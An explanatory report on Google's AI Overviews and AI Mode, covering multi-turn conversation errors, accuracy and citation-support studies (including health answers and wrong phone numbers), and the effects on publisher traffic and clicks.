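Suppose AI Mode gets the second answer wrong and names induction as the cheaper type to buy. "It" now means an induction hob, so AI Mode searches for whether copper pans work on one and correctly reports that most don't, because induction needs a magnetic base. The user then decides to replace a set of pans that would have worked on the cheaper hob. The new search doesn't expose the mistake, because the query is about the wrong hob.

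Language models are prone to this kind of problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as maths problems and writing code into pieces, then gave them to 15 models one message at a time. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the full instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the new wording caused little of the loss. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then rely on those answers.

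Handa and Azad (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*. Their setup is closer to AI Mode because the systems searched a collection of documents before each answer. They turned 750 questions into conversations and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality dropped by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one.

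They found two causes. Sometimes the conversational wording led the search to the wrong documents. In other cases, the system found the right documents, but the model failed to combine information from different turns. Better rewriting could help with the first problem but might not solve the second.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's own earlier answers make its final answer worse. They replaced those earlier answers in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then looked at 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. In 64% of them, replacing a single earlier answer could improve the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing.

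An early answer is therefore often harmless, but a bad one can make later answers wrong too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) includes cases in which a model invented a detail and kept using it over several turns, which led to a wrong final answer.

None of these experiments tested AI Mode, and they split one problem across several messages, whereas people using Search often ask a new question each time. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 51.3 to 42.6. But the follow-ups may have been harder than the opening questions, and AI Mode has since moved to newer models.

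### When the user changes the subject

After asking about the copper pans, the user types "What about dishwashers?" The user could be asking whether copper pans can go in a dishwasher, or could have moved on to buying one. The system answers about pans to someone shopping for a dishwasher if it keeps too much context, or lists dishwashers to someone who only wants to know how to wash a pan if it drops too much.

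*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) compared what happens when users add details, revise them or switch to a related task. In maths problems, models found switching hardest. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% on the original problems to 87.5% after two switches, but only to 97% after two revisions.

The pattern was different in the information-search test. GPT-5.5 answered 65% of the questions correctly when given all the details at once, 62% after two task switches, and 46% when users revealed details gradually. The test had 100 questions, so the three-point difference could easily be chance, but the 19-point drop is less likely to be. For searches like these, leaving important details for later may be riskier than changing the task.

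Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same search test fell from 51% to 40% when the researchers combined all three kinds of change. The new task always shared some details with the old one, so the results don't show how well a model performs when someone switches from asking about hobs to asking about football, where it would need to ignore nearly everything that came before.

### When the user corrects the answer

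The user might reply to the second answer with "No, I meant cheaper to run." AI Mode then needs to search for running costs and probably recommend induction instead. If the user had already asked about the copper pans, AI Mode also needs to update that answer, even though the user didn't complain about it, because it was about the ceramic hob and the pans may not work on induction.

A vague correction is harder to use. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that wrongly looks for flights before 6 p.m. When the traveller rejects a suggested flight, the rejection shows that something is wrong, but not whether the assistant misunderstood the time, the airport or the price.

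Starting again would remove the mistake but also the details the assistant had understood correctly. Morosini and colleagues built a system that estimates which earlier interpretation is most likely to be wrong. It removes that interpretation if it is confident enough, and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. After a failed suggestion, the system reached the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative they tested. Google hasn't said whether AI Mode does anything similar.

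The user's correction can also be wrong. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that in medical conversations, larger models could often keep to a correct answer, but had more trouble when they should have declined to choose an answer and the user kept suggesting incorrect ones.

Users can make a correction easier to follow by repeating all the important details. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated them, GPT-4o's average score across four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it got the full instruction at the start. The person with the copper pans may therefore do better with a new search that names the hob and the pans than with a fourth follow-up.

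### Google's claims about preference and relevance

When Google released the feature in January, it said its testing had found that people "prefer an experience that flows naturally into a conversation". It also said keeping the context from an AI Overview made Search more helpful. Google's post does not describe the test or give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

It also doesn't specify what people preferred this experience to. Many would probably like it more than opening AI Mode separately and retyping everything, but they might like it less than a follow-up field that left the search results visible. The general claim about context is easier to believe, since a follow-up such as "Which of those is cheaper?" can't work without context.

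In May, Google added that as people explore further, "the links and supporting articles get even more relevant". It published no measurements for this either. The claim is plausible in the hob example, because a page about copper pans matches the third question better than a general buying guide does. But the user could have found the same page by typing "copper pans ceramic hob" into ordinary Search. To support a stronger claim, Google would need to compare the links in AI Mode with the results of a complete query written by a person.

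Rijo described experiments by the marketing agency DEJAN suggesting that AI Mode uses FastSearch, a Google system that returns faster but lower-quality results than the full ranking process. Google hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, even a well-written follow-up query could produce weaker links in AI Mode than the same words would on the results page.

### AI Overviews that expand by themselves

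In late August, some AI Overviews began to open in full without the user selecting "Show more". The marketing consultant Chris Long noticed the change, and Google confirmed it in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable (*Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button*, 2026). The "Ask anything" field also appeared automatically, which removed a step between a search and AI Mode. The user still had to send a follow-up to start a conversation.

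Google said this happened for some queries, on topics where its systems judged it most useful. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, found that on desktop it happened with every definition he looked up. Many of the expanded summaries filled the browser window, so he had to scroll to see any search results. The same searches on a phone still showed the shorter version.

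Definitions are an odd place to encourage a conversation, since someone who looks up a word often needs only a sentence. But people who look up an unfamiliar idea may well want an example or a simpler explanation, and Google may have seen this in its own data. If a user has started scrolling below the AI Overview, Google cancels the expansion so that the page doesn't jump.

Google said in its statement that its research showed users find the new version more helpful and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration", but it again gave no figures. More follow-ups don't necessarily mean more satisfied users, because a field that is already open will attract more questions than one behind a button.

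### Multiple-choice follow-ups

In the autumn, Google tested ways for people to continue without typing a question, several of which led from an AI Overview to AI Mode. *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (Schwartz, 2026) showed a row of options at the top of the summary. Selecting one opened AI Mode instead of changing the results page, although the options looked like a way to narrow the search. On 3 December, *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel* (Schwartz, 2026) described a row of ready-made follow-up questions, which Schwartz thought was rare but probably not new.

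*Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode* (Sachin Patel, 2026) describes another test, which Patel found on 17 November. An AI Overview included about three questions with answers to choose from. After the user had answered them all, a button appeared that opened AI Mode.

Google tried similar formats within AI Mode. In September it tested questions that allow more than one answer (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options*), and by the end of November it was testing a multiple-choice questionnaire (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*). People could also select a picture in AI Mode's results and ask about it directly (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Ask A Follow Up On Image Results*).

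Questions like these could prevent some of the errors that researchers have found in long conversations. If AI Mode offered the person buying a hob a choice between "cheaper to buy" and "cheaper to run", it wouldn't have to guess. The choices also help people who don't know which details matter.

But a short list can leave out what the user wants. Someone choosing a hob might care most about whether a parent with poor eyesight can use the controls, and pick "easy to clean" because it is the closest option. AI Mode would then treat cleaning as a priority in the rest of the conversation. *Google AI Mode Testing Paginated Responses With Skip Button* (Schwartz, 2026) describes one version from early September with a button for skipping the questions, so people don't have to pick an answer when none of them fits.

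## How accurate and well sourced the AI answers are

Researchers check whether an AI answer is true, whether the linked pages support it, and whether those pages are good sources. An answer can pass one test and fail the other two. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the win, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Germain's page supported the answer, but the answer was false and the page was a bad source.

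### How often the answers are true

The most widely reported accuracy figure comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested AI Overviews at the newspaper's request. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Another AI model graded the results. AI Overviews answered correctly 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. The grader checked only the fact the question asked for, so a summary with the right year and three wrong details still counted as correct.

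A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The wrong answers probably make little difference. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version of the test, which Google built. The second complaint is more serious, because few people ask Google hard trivia questions and AI Overviews may do better on everyday ones.

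AI Mode came first among nine AI tools in an earlier, much smaller test that the Washington Post ran with librarians in August 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the test had 30 difficult questions and three librarians. Thirty questions are too few to separate tools of similar quality, and AI Mode has since moved to newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash.

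Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) was the first large test after the redesign. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, ran its tests from 19 May to 1 July on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. AI Mode correctly answered 90% to 100% of questions with known answers, such as who holds a particular office, and AI Overviews 85% to 90%. Both were fully accurate on only about 75% of questions about news from the previous few days. The report doesn't name the models, though Gemini 3.5 Flash became AI Mode's default on the day testing began. The questions differed from Oumi's, so the results don't show whether accuracy rose or fell after February.

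The two features differed more on questions with a false premise. AI Mode rejected the premise about 80% of the time, but AI Overviews did so only about half the time. When a tester asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, the AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. This weakness particularly affects the new box because typed questions lead to AI Overviews rather than AI Mode.

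NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar test from mid-July. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. Google showed an AI Overview for all but three, and most of those summaries debunked the story. One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had actually shelled it, and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

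Together, though, the summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed to challenge false stories more often than ordinary search links did. The scoring was generous to the links, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

### Health questions

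In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues ran the most detailed test since the redesign. From 16 to 18 September, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote separate marking criteria for each question. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 marked the Overviews against those criteria and gave them 38.2% of the available points.

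That score makes the answers look more wrong than they were. AI Overviews lost most of their accuracy points by leaving out information, and HealthBench's criteria were written for longer answers than Google usually gives. When a question described an emergency, 94.9% of the summaries told the person to seek care with appropriate urgency.

For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one of them. A more general check for factual errors had passed 93.4% of the summaries it covered, so a grader who asks only whether anything looks wrong can evidently miss mistakes that a doctor would expect.

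Other reviews also found that AI Overviews leave out important information. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues' account of that audit, the vast majority of the summaries omitted basic medical safeguards. *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, by NHS Knowledge and Library Services, found that both features usually gave accurate information and picked out the main themes of a British health plan, but often left out detail and context.

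### Whether the linked pages support the answer

The Star gives an example of an AI Overview that was false despite linking to a good source. The question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The answer was that there was no record of his induction, but the overview linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him as a member.

Three large studies measured how often the cited pages support what AI Overviews say. The largest, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), collected 55,393 trending searches in March and April, before the new box. It split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the cited pages. The model found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

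| Study | Questions | Date in 2026 | What the checker read | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Hard trivia | February | Only the passages that Google linked to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, half of them about sport | March–April | The full text of all the cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | September | The pages cited for each statement | About 57% |

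Much of the spread probably comes from differences in method. If the evidence for a claim was two paragraphs below the linked passage, Xu and colleagues' checker would find it, but Oumi's would reject the claim. The Agnoli figure is an estimate with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. It leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up a fifth of all statements in the summaries.

The 11% figure could also be too high. Xu and colleagues didn't read social media posts or videos, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. According to NPR, Google responded that AI Overviews sometimes draw on several pages. That doesn't explain the result, because the checker compared each claim with all the cited pages it could read.

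Better answers haven't always come with better citations. In Oumi's test, the move to Gemini 3 made AI Overviews more accurate, but the share of correct answers that their citations didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In all, 39% of the summaries were both correct and fully supported. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between a health answer's score and how well its citations supported it. Summaries without citations scored about the same as those with them.

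The model may be answering from its training and then adding links that seem to fit, though Agnoli and colleagues couldn't confirm this. Whatever the cause, a link beside a health claim doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, so users have to open the page to check it.

### Which sources the answers use

AI Overviews often cite different pages from the ones listed below them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of pages for thousands of searches in December 2025. On average, only 18% of the pages in either set appeared in both. Query fan-out, which runs extra searches, may explain some of the difference.

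The different sources that AI Overviews cite aren't necessarily worse. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 for credibility, using ratings that cover mainly news sites. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of results, but the top three ordinary links scored slightly higher than the AI Overview's sources. The AI Overview's choice of sources therefore offers little to people who usually click one of the first few results, but may be more useful to those who read the whole page.

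The same study found that 14% of AI Overview citations came from social media, forums and YouTube, compared with 50% of ordinary first-page links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) also found a lower share for social platforms, but the gap was smaller (8.5% compared with 13.4%).

The results are less favourable on health. For *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) collected 1,920 responses from Google and its Chinese competitor Baidu in May. In the United States, Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Google's parent company owns YouTube, so the pattern may reflect self-interest. Many of the most-cited videos came from hospitals, but a general entertainment channel, The Infographics Show, also ranked near the top.

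In Agnoli and colleagues' September test, AI Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on universities and governments, than the top five ordinary results did. The Overviews' sources also scored slightly lower on four of six credibility measures. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises another audit, by Kakimov and colleagues, in which AI Overviews on health and money questions cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after allowing for how highly each page ranked.

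The language of a question also affects which sources the answer cites. When Zha and Chang asked the same health questions from Japan in English and in Japanese, 17% of the citations were Japanese for the English questions, compared with 58% for the Japanese ones. An English speaker in Tokyo could therefore get good American advice about a medicine or screening programme that works differently in Japan.

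None of these comparisons covers AI Mode. Grossman and colleagues tested Gemini separately, but it is a different product. Common Sense Media checked AI Mode's sources but combined them with those from AI Overviews. Of more than 2,100 citations, 29% led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. The report doesn't include ordinary search results for the same questions, so it can't show whether AI Mode's sources are better or worse.

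### From an error rate to a number of errors

At 91% accuracy, a million answers to questions like Oumi's would include 90,000 wrong ones. That error rate may not hold for Google searches in general, but Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, applied it to 5 trillion searches a year, assumed that half of them show an AI Overview, and estimated 225 billion wrong answers a year.

Chandler's total depends heavily on how often AI Overviews are assumed to appear. They appeared for 51.5% of Grossman and colleagues' most representative set of real searches, but for only 13.7% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected. Using the 13.7% figure would reduce the total to about 62 billion. Neither set is a random sample of what people type into Google.

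The 9% error rate is just as hard to apply elsewhere, because it comes from questions chosen for their difficulty. Oumi also counted each question once, although a wrong answer to a popular question could reach far more people than a wrong answer to an obscure one. A reliable total would need a random sample of actual searches, with popular questions counted as often as people ask them. Even then, counting false statements would miss failures such as the "disregard" fault, in which the reply made no factual claim.

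### The Salem police number

In June 2025, Google gave people searching for the police non-emergency line in Salem, Oregon, the phone number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. He started getting voicemails about erratic drivers. Mitchell told AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that his number didn't appear anywhere else on the internet, so she concluded that Google's AI had made it up. Google didn't confirm this. It told AARP, without giving figures, that AI Overviews were as accurate as "other well-established search features".

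The case happened almost a year before the new box. KTVQ's *Billings police* describes a similar problem in Montana, where AI Overviews gave one phone number that was out of service and another that belonged to an orthodontist. A university shop also got calls meant for the police. In 2026, Common Sense Media found that both AI Overviews and AI Mode sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

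Wrong phone numbers are especially bad because they are hard to spot. Someone who knows a little history may notice a false sentence about it, but a wrong phone number looks much like a right one. An accuracy percentage also counts a wrong police number the same as a wrong museum opening date, though the wrong police number can do more harm.

### Roberts's objection and Google's quality systems

Sarah T. Roberts told GBH that AI makes an already opaque ranking system harder to examine. The wrong phone number in the Salem case appeared on no page, so nobody could open the source, see the mistake and ask its owner to correct it, as they could with an ordinary search result.

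AI Overviews are also less stable than ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues measured how closely two ranked lists of sources matched, where 1 means they are identical. When they ran the same search twice, the score was 0.86 for ordinary results and 0.69 for AI Overviews. After a trivial edit, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the scores were 0.74 and 0.49. Common Sense Media repeated history questions in both AI features and got materially different answers 43% of the time.

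Roberts's objection is weaker for the answers themselves. Unlike a ranked list, an AI Overview contains factual claims of its own, which outsiders can compare with its sources, as Xu and colleagues did almost 100,000 times. Outsiders can show that an answer is wrong, but they usually can't find out why Google's system produced it.

In its 2025 account of AI Overviews, Google pointed to its existing ranking systems, and to testing by human raters and by people trying to provoke bad answers. It said AI Overviews were designed to show only information that high-quality web results support, with a stricter standard for topics that affect people's health or money. It said AI Mode's training rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support.

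The evidence for the higher bar is mixed. Health had the best citation support of any topic in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%, but that figure is based on only 74 AI Overviews about trending subjects. Agnoli and colleagues' much larger health test used longer questions and a stricter checker, and its results were far worse. Both studies found too many unsupported claims for Google's design goal to describe accurately what users get.

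Google fairly criticizes outside tests for using unusual questions, but it hasn't published an error rate for AI Overviews or AI Mode based on a representative sample of searches, even though it has the data to do so. The closest figure is for Gemini 3 working alone, which gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test, according to The Star. Google said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on Search, but it didn't say by how much.

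### Longer questions and attachments

A longer question gives Search more context but also more details to miss, so it could make the answer either more or less accurate. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, the questions that got an AI Overview with no citations to check it against averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for those that got citations. High-risk questions also went without citations 17.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

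That doesn't show that longer questions make answers less accurate. The long questions were often about harder problems, and the main findings were similar when the researchers looked only at single questions of up to 44 words. They also sent the questions to Google through an automated service, so nobody typed them into the new box or used its AI query suggestions. None of the studies described here tested the effect of length directly by asking the same medical question in a short and a long version and having doctors mark both answers.

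There is even less evidence about attachments. The tests of AI Overviews don't cover them, because adding a file or photo takes the user to AI Mode. Common Sense Media uploaded homework to AI Mode, which returned complete work for all 180 assignments. But the test measured whether AI Mode would do a pupil's homework, and the report doesn't give the number of correct answers.

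## Effects on website visits and advertising

A website gets a visit from a search when someone clicks its link on Google's page. The site can then show ads, sell something or persuade the reader to subscribe. Google can earn money from the search without that visit, because it sells the ads on its own page.

### Why a follow-up field could reduce visits

Someone who wanted to know the difference between an induction hob and a ceramic one used to have a good reason to open a buying guide, which might also cover prices and pans. Now an AI Overview may answer the question on Google's page, and the person can ask about prices and pans in the field below it. The guide's publisher could lose the visit even if Google used the guide to write the answer.

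The conversation could also lead to visits that wouldn't have happened otherwise. For example, a person who learns that copper pans don't work on induction may go looking for new pans. The main click studies don't show which effect is larger for the new box, because all their data is from before May 2026. They measure AI Overviews and, in one case, AI Mode.

### Searches can rise while visits fall

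Visits equal searches multiplied by the average number of clicks per search. Suppose people make 1,000 gardening searches a day and click through to a website an average of 0.6 times per search, which gives 600 visits. If clicks per search fall by a fifth, to 0.48, and the number of searches stays the same, visits fall to 480.

| | Searches | Clicks per search | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0.60 | 600 |
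| Searches rise 10% | 1,100 | 0.48 | 528 |
| Searches rise 25% | 1,250 | 0.48 | 600 |
| Searches rise 40% | 1,400 | 0.48 | 672 |

Google could truthfully announce a record number of searches in any of the last three rows, but websites would lose visits in the first of those three rows and gain visits in the last.

The click-through rate depends on how Google counts follow-ups. Suppose someone who used to make one search and click once now also asks a follow-up, but still clicks only once. If the follow-up counts as a second search, the click-through rate halves even though websites get as many visits as before. A steady total can also hide large losses for particular sites. If a gardening magazine loses 200 visits a day and a forum gains 200, the total doesn't change.

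### Pew's browsing data

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and published its findings on clicks that July. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The panel made 68,879 different searches. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers loaded the results page for each search, checked whether it had an AI Overview, and matched it with what the person had done next.

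About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

Part of that gap could come from the kinds of search. Google shows AI Overviews more often for questions, and many questions need only a short answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and grammar of each query and for each person's own habits. But those adjustments can't capture everything about what a person wanted, and Chapekis and colleagues state that their data can't show cause. They also loaded the pages up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may never have seen the AI Overview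 recorded for their search.

In the adjusted results, the click gap narrowed a little as queries got longer. If that still holds, websites might lose fewer clicks per AI Overview on the long questions that the new box encourages than on short ones. However, long questions also bring up more AI Overviews.

### Where the 58% figure comes from

Many reports state that AI Overviews reduce clicks by 58%. That figure comes from *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), a study by Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. Pew also published a figure of 58%, but it was the share of people in its panel who saw at least one AI summary during the month.

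Law took 150,000 search terms that triggered an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational ones that didn't. For both groups, he compared the click-through rate of the top-ranked page on desktop computers with the rate in December 2023, before AI Overviews. The calculation has three steps:

1. For terms without an AI Overview, the rate fell from 7.6% to 3.9%, roughly by half.
2. For terms with one, the rate started at 7.3%. If it had fallen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7%.
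3. It actually fell to 1.6%, which is 58% below 3.7%.

Law's figures don't support his conclusion that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that a top page could once have earned. Of 100 clicks in 2023, about 51 would have remained after the general decline, and about 22 actually did. AI Overviews therefore account for at most around 30 of the lost clicks, and whatever reduced clicks on the other terms accounts for 49.

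Even the 30% estimate may be too high, because the searches Google picks for AI Overviews may be the same ones people were already taking to chatbots. The estimated loss was smaller for results further down the page, at 19% for the tenth. None of these figures describes a website's total traffic, which also includes visits from searches for its name, visits from phones, and readers who arrive without Google.

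### An experiment that removed AI Overviews

The best causal evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google Search, Search with AI Overviews removed, or AI Mode for every search. When it removed an AI Overview, it moved the results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups reported no change or weren't sure.

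AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, for about 42% of searches. The results for those searches were:

| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38% when they appeared. In a later version of the analysis, which news reports often quote, the figure is 39.8%. For searches that wouldn't have triggered an AI Overview, the two groups clicked at similar rates, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The loss came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, while those lower down made no measurable difference.

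The effect on total clicks was smaller because most searches had no AI Overview. Over the two weeks, people with ordinary Search each clicked through to websites about 51 times, roughly 15% fewer than people without AI Overviews, who did so about 60 times. The difference would grow if Google showed AI Overviews more often.

Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in how many searches people made, which counts against the idea that extra searches make up for lost clicks. But the estimate is imprecise enough that AI Overviews could have increased searches by about a fifth, and two weeks may be too short for people to form new habits. People rated Search about equally satisfying with and without AI Overviews.

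The AI Mode group is the most relevant to the new follow-up path, but its results are the least reliable. Participants in this group averaged 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in ordinary Search, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. But many people removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not have been typical. The experiment also sent every search to AI Mode, including searches for a particular website. People who choose to enter AI Mode by asking a follow-up may click more or less than this group did.

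### Wikipedia's lost visits

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. Google released AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany until 2025, so the German articles give an idea of how visits to the English ones would have changed without AI Overviews.

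Average monthly search visits to the English articles fell by 15.7% between the months before the US release of AI Overviews and the rest of 2024. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8% over the same period, which suggests that AI Overviews caused only part of the English decline. Adjusting for the German decline leaves a loss of about 5.5%, and a similar comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

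This estimate is much lower than the experiment's 38% partly because it covers all search visits. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and most searches there had no AI Overview in 2024. The method also assumes that English and German readers' habits would have changed in the same way without AI Overviews. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than German readers that year, some of the 5.5% is due to ChatGPT.

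### Publisher traffic after May 2026

Publishers' search traffic was already falling before the redesign. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Chartbeat, whose software many publishers use to count readers. Average weekly page views from all sources fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, a normal change for a year without a big election. ChatGPT and other chatbots accounted for less than 1% of page views, so they replaced very little of the lost search traffic.

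Publishers' visits from Google Search fell faster in 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported in September that visits from Google's Discover feed had also declined faster, while visits from people who went straight to a site or followed privately shared links had grown.

In North America, search supplied 12% of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). A lower share doesn't by itself mean fewer visits from search, because other sources may have grown (Southern, 2026, *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*). But Rijo reported that overall traffic held steady. If that was true in North America, page views from search fell by about 43%, close to the 40% in Southern's September report.

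These large losses continued after Google released the new box, but that doesn't show that the box caused them. Google made other changes to Search in the same months, and more people may have started using chatbots.

Broader traffic figures are even harder to connect to Search. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that US visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but the count includes visits from every source, and November 2024 had a presidential election.

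SparkToro, an audience research company, found that visits to the world's top million websites had fallen 12% since 2022, although 24% more people were online. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, lists several possible causes besides AI, including apps and unusually high web use during the Covid pandemic. Southern (2026), in *Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows*, reported that visits to sites outside the top 100 barely changed. If AI answers had taken many visits from these sites, their total should have fallen, unless they gained other readers.

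Some publishers expect much worse. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight British publishers by their trade body, the AOP. The study forecasts that their Google search traffic will have halved by the third quarter of 2027.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that overall traffic to websites has fallen sharply. In a 2025 blog post quoted by Digiday, Liz Reid wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". Reid has also described total click volume as "relatively stable", and Nick Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

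This could be true even if many publishers are losing visits. A news site can lose readers while forums, shops and video sites gain them, and Google's record number of searches in early 2026 could make up for fewer clicks per search. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That is weak evidence about total clicks, because it is the largest fall the company reported and it measures a rate. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing total clicks to outside websites, broken down by type of site and country.

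Google also claims that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. This is plausible, since someone who opens a page after reading a summary may be more interested in it. But Agarwal and Sen, describing their experiment in ProMarket, reported no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they opened or how often they left quickly. Those measures don't include purchases or subscriptions, so a shop could still be getting better customers.

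In Tech Brew's *Google exec says link lists aren't going away as search transforms*, Reid said Search isn't useful unless the web is thriving, and that Google probably cares about this more than any other company. Google does need other people's pages to write its answers, but its long-term interest in healthy publishers can conflict with its short-term interest in keeping people on its own page, especially when chatbots compete for the same questions. That competition also partly supports Google's case, because if Google removed AI Overviews, some people would take their questions to ChatGPT, and publishers wouldn't get those visits back. The browser experiment couldn't measure this over the long run.

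### More prominent links

Google has repeatedly changed how its AI answers show links. Two weeks before I/O, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced updates that included more direct links, source previews, community discussions and easier access to publications the user subscribes to, according to eWeek's *Google Unveils 5 New AI Search Features*. On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Reid told Tech Brew that AI Overviews on some timely stories now often include a large carousel of publishers.

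Better links probably bring publishers more visits. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* reports that links inside the text of AI Overviews sent more traffic to publishers when Google first tested them. But the test compared AI Overviews with and without those links, so it doesn't show how many visits publishers would get with no AI Overview at all.

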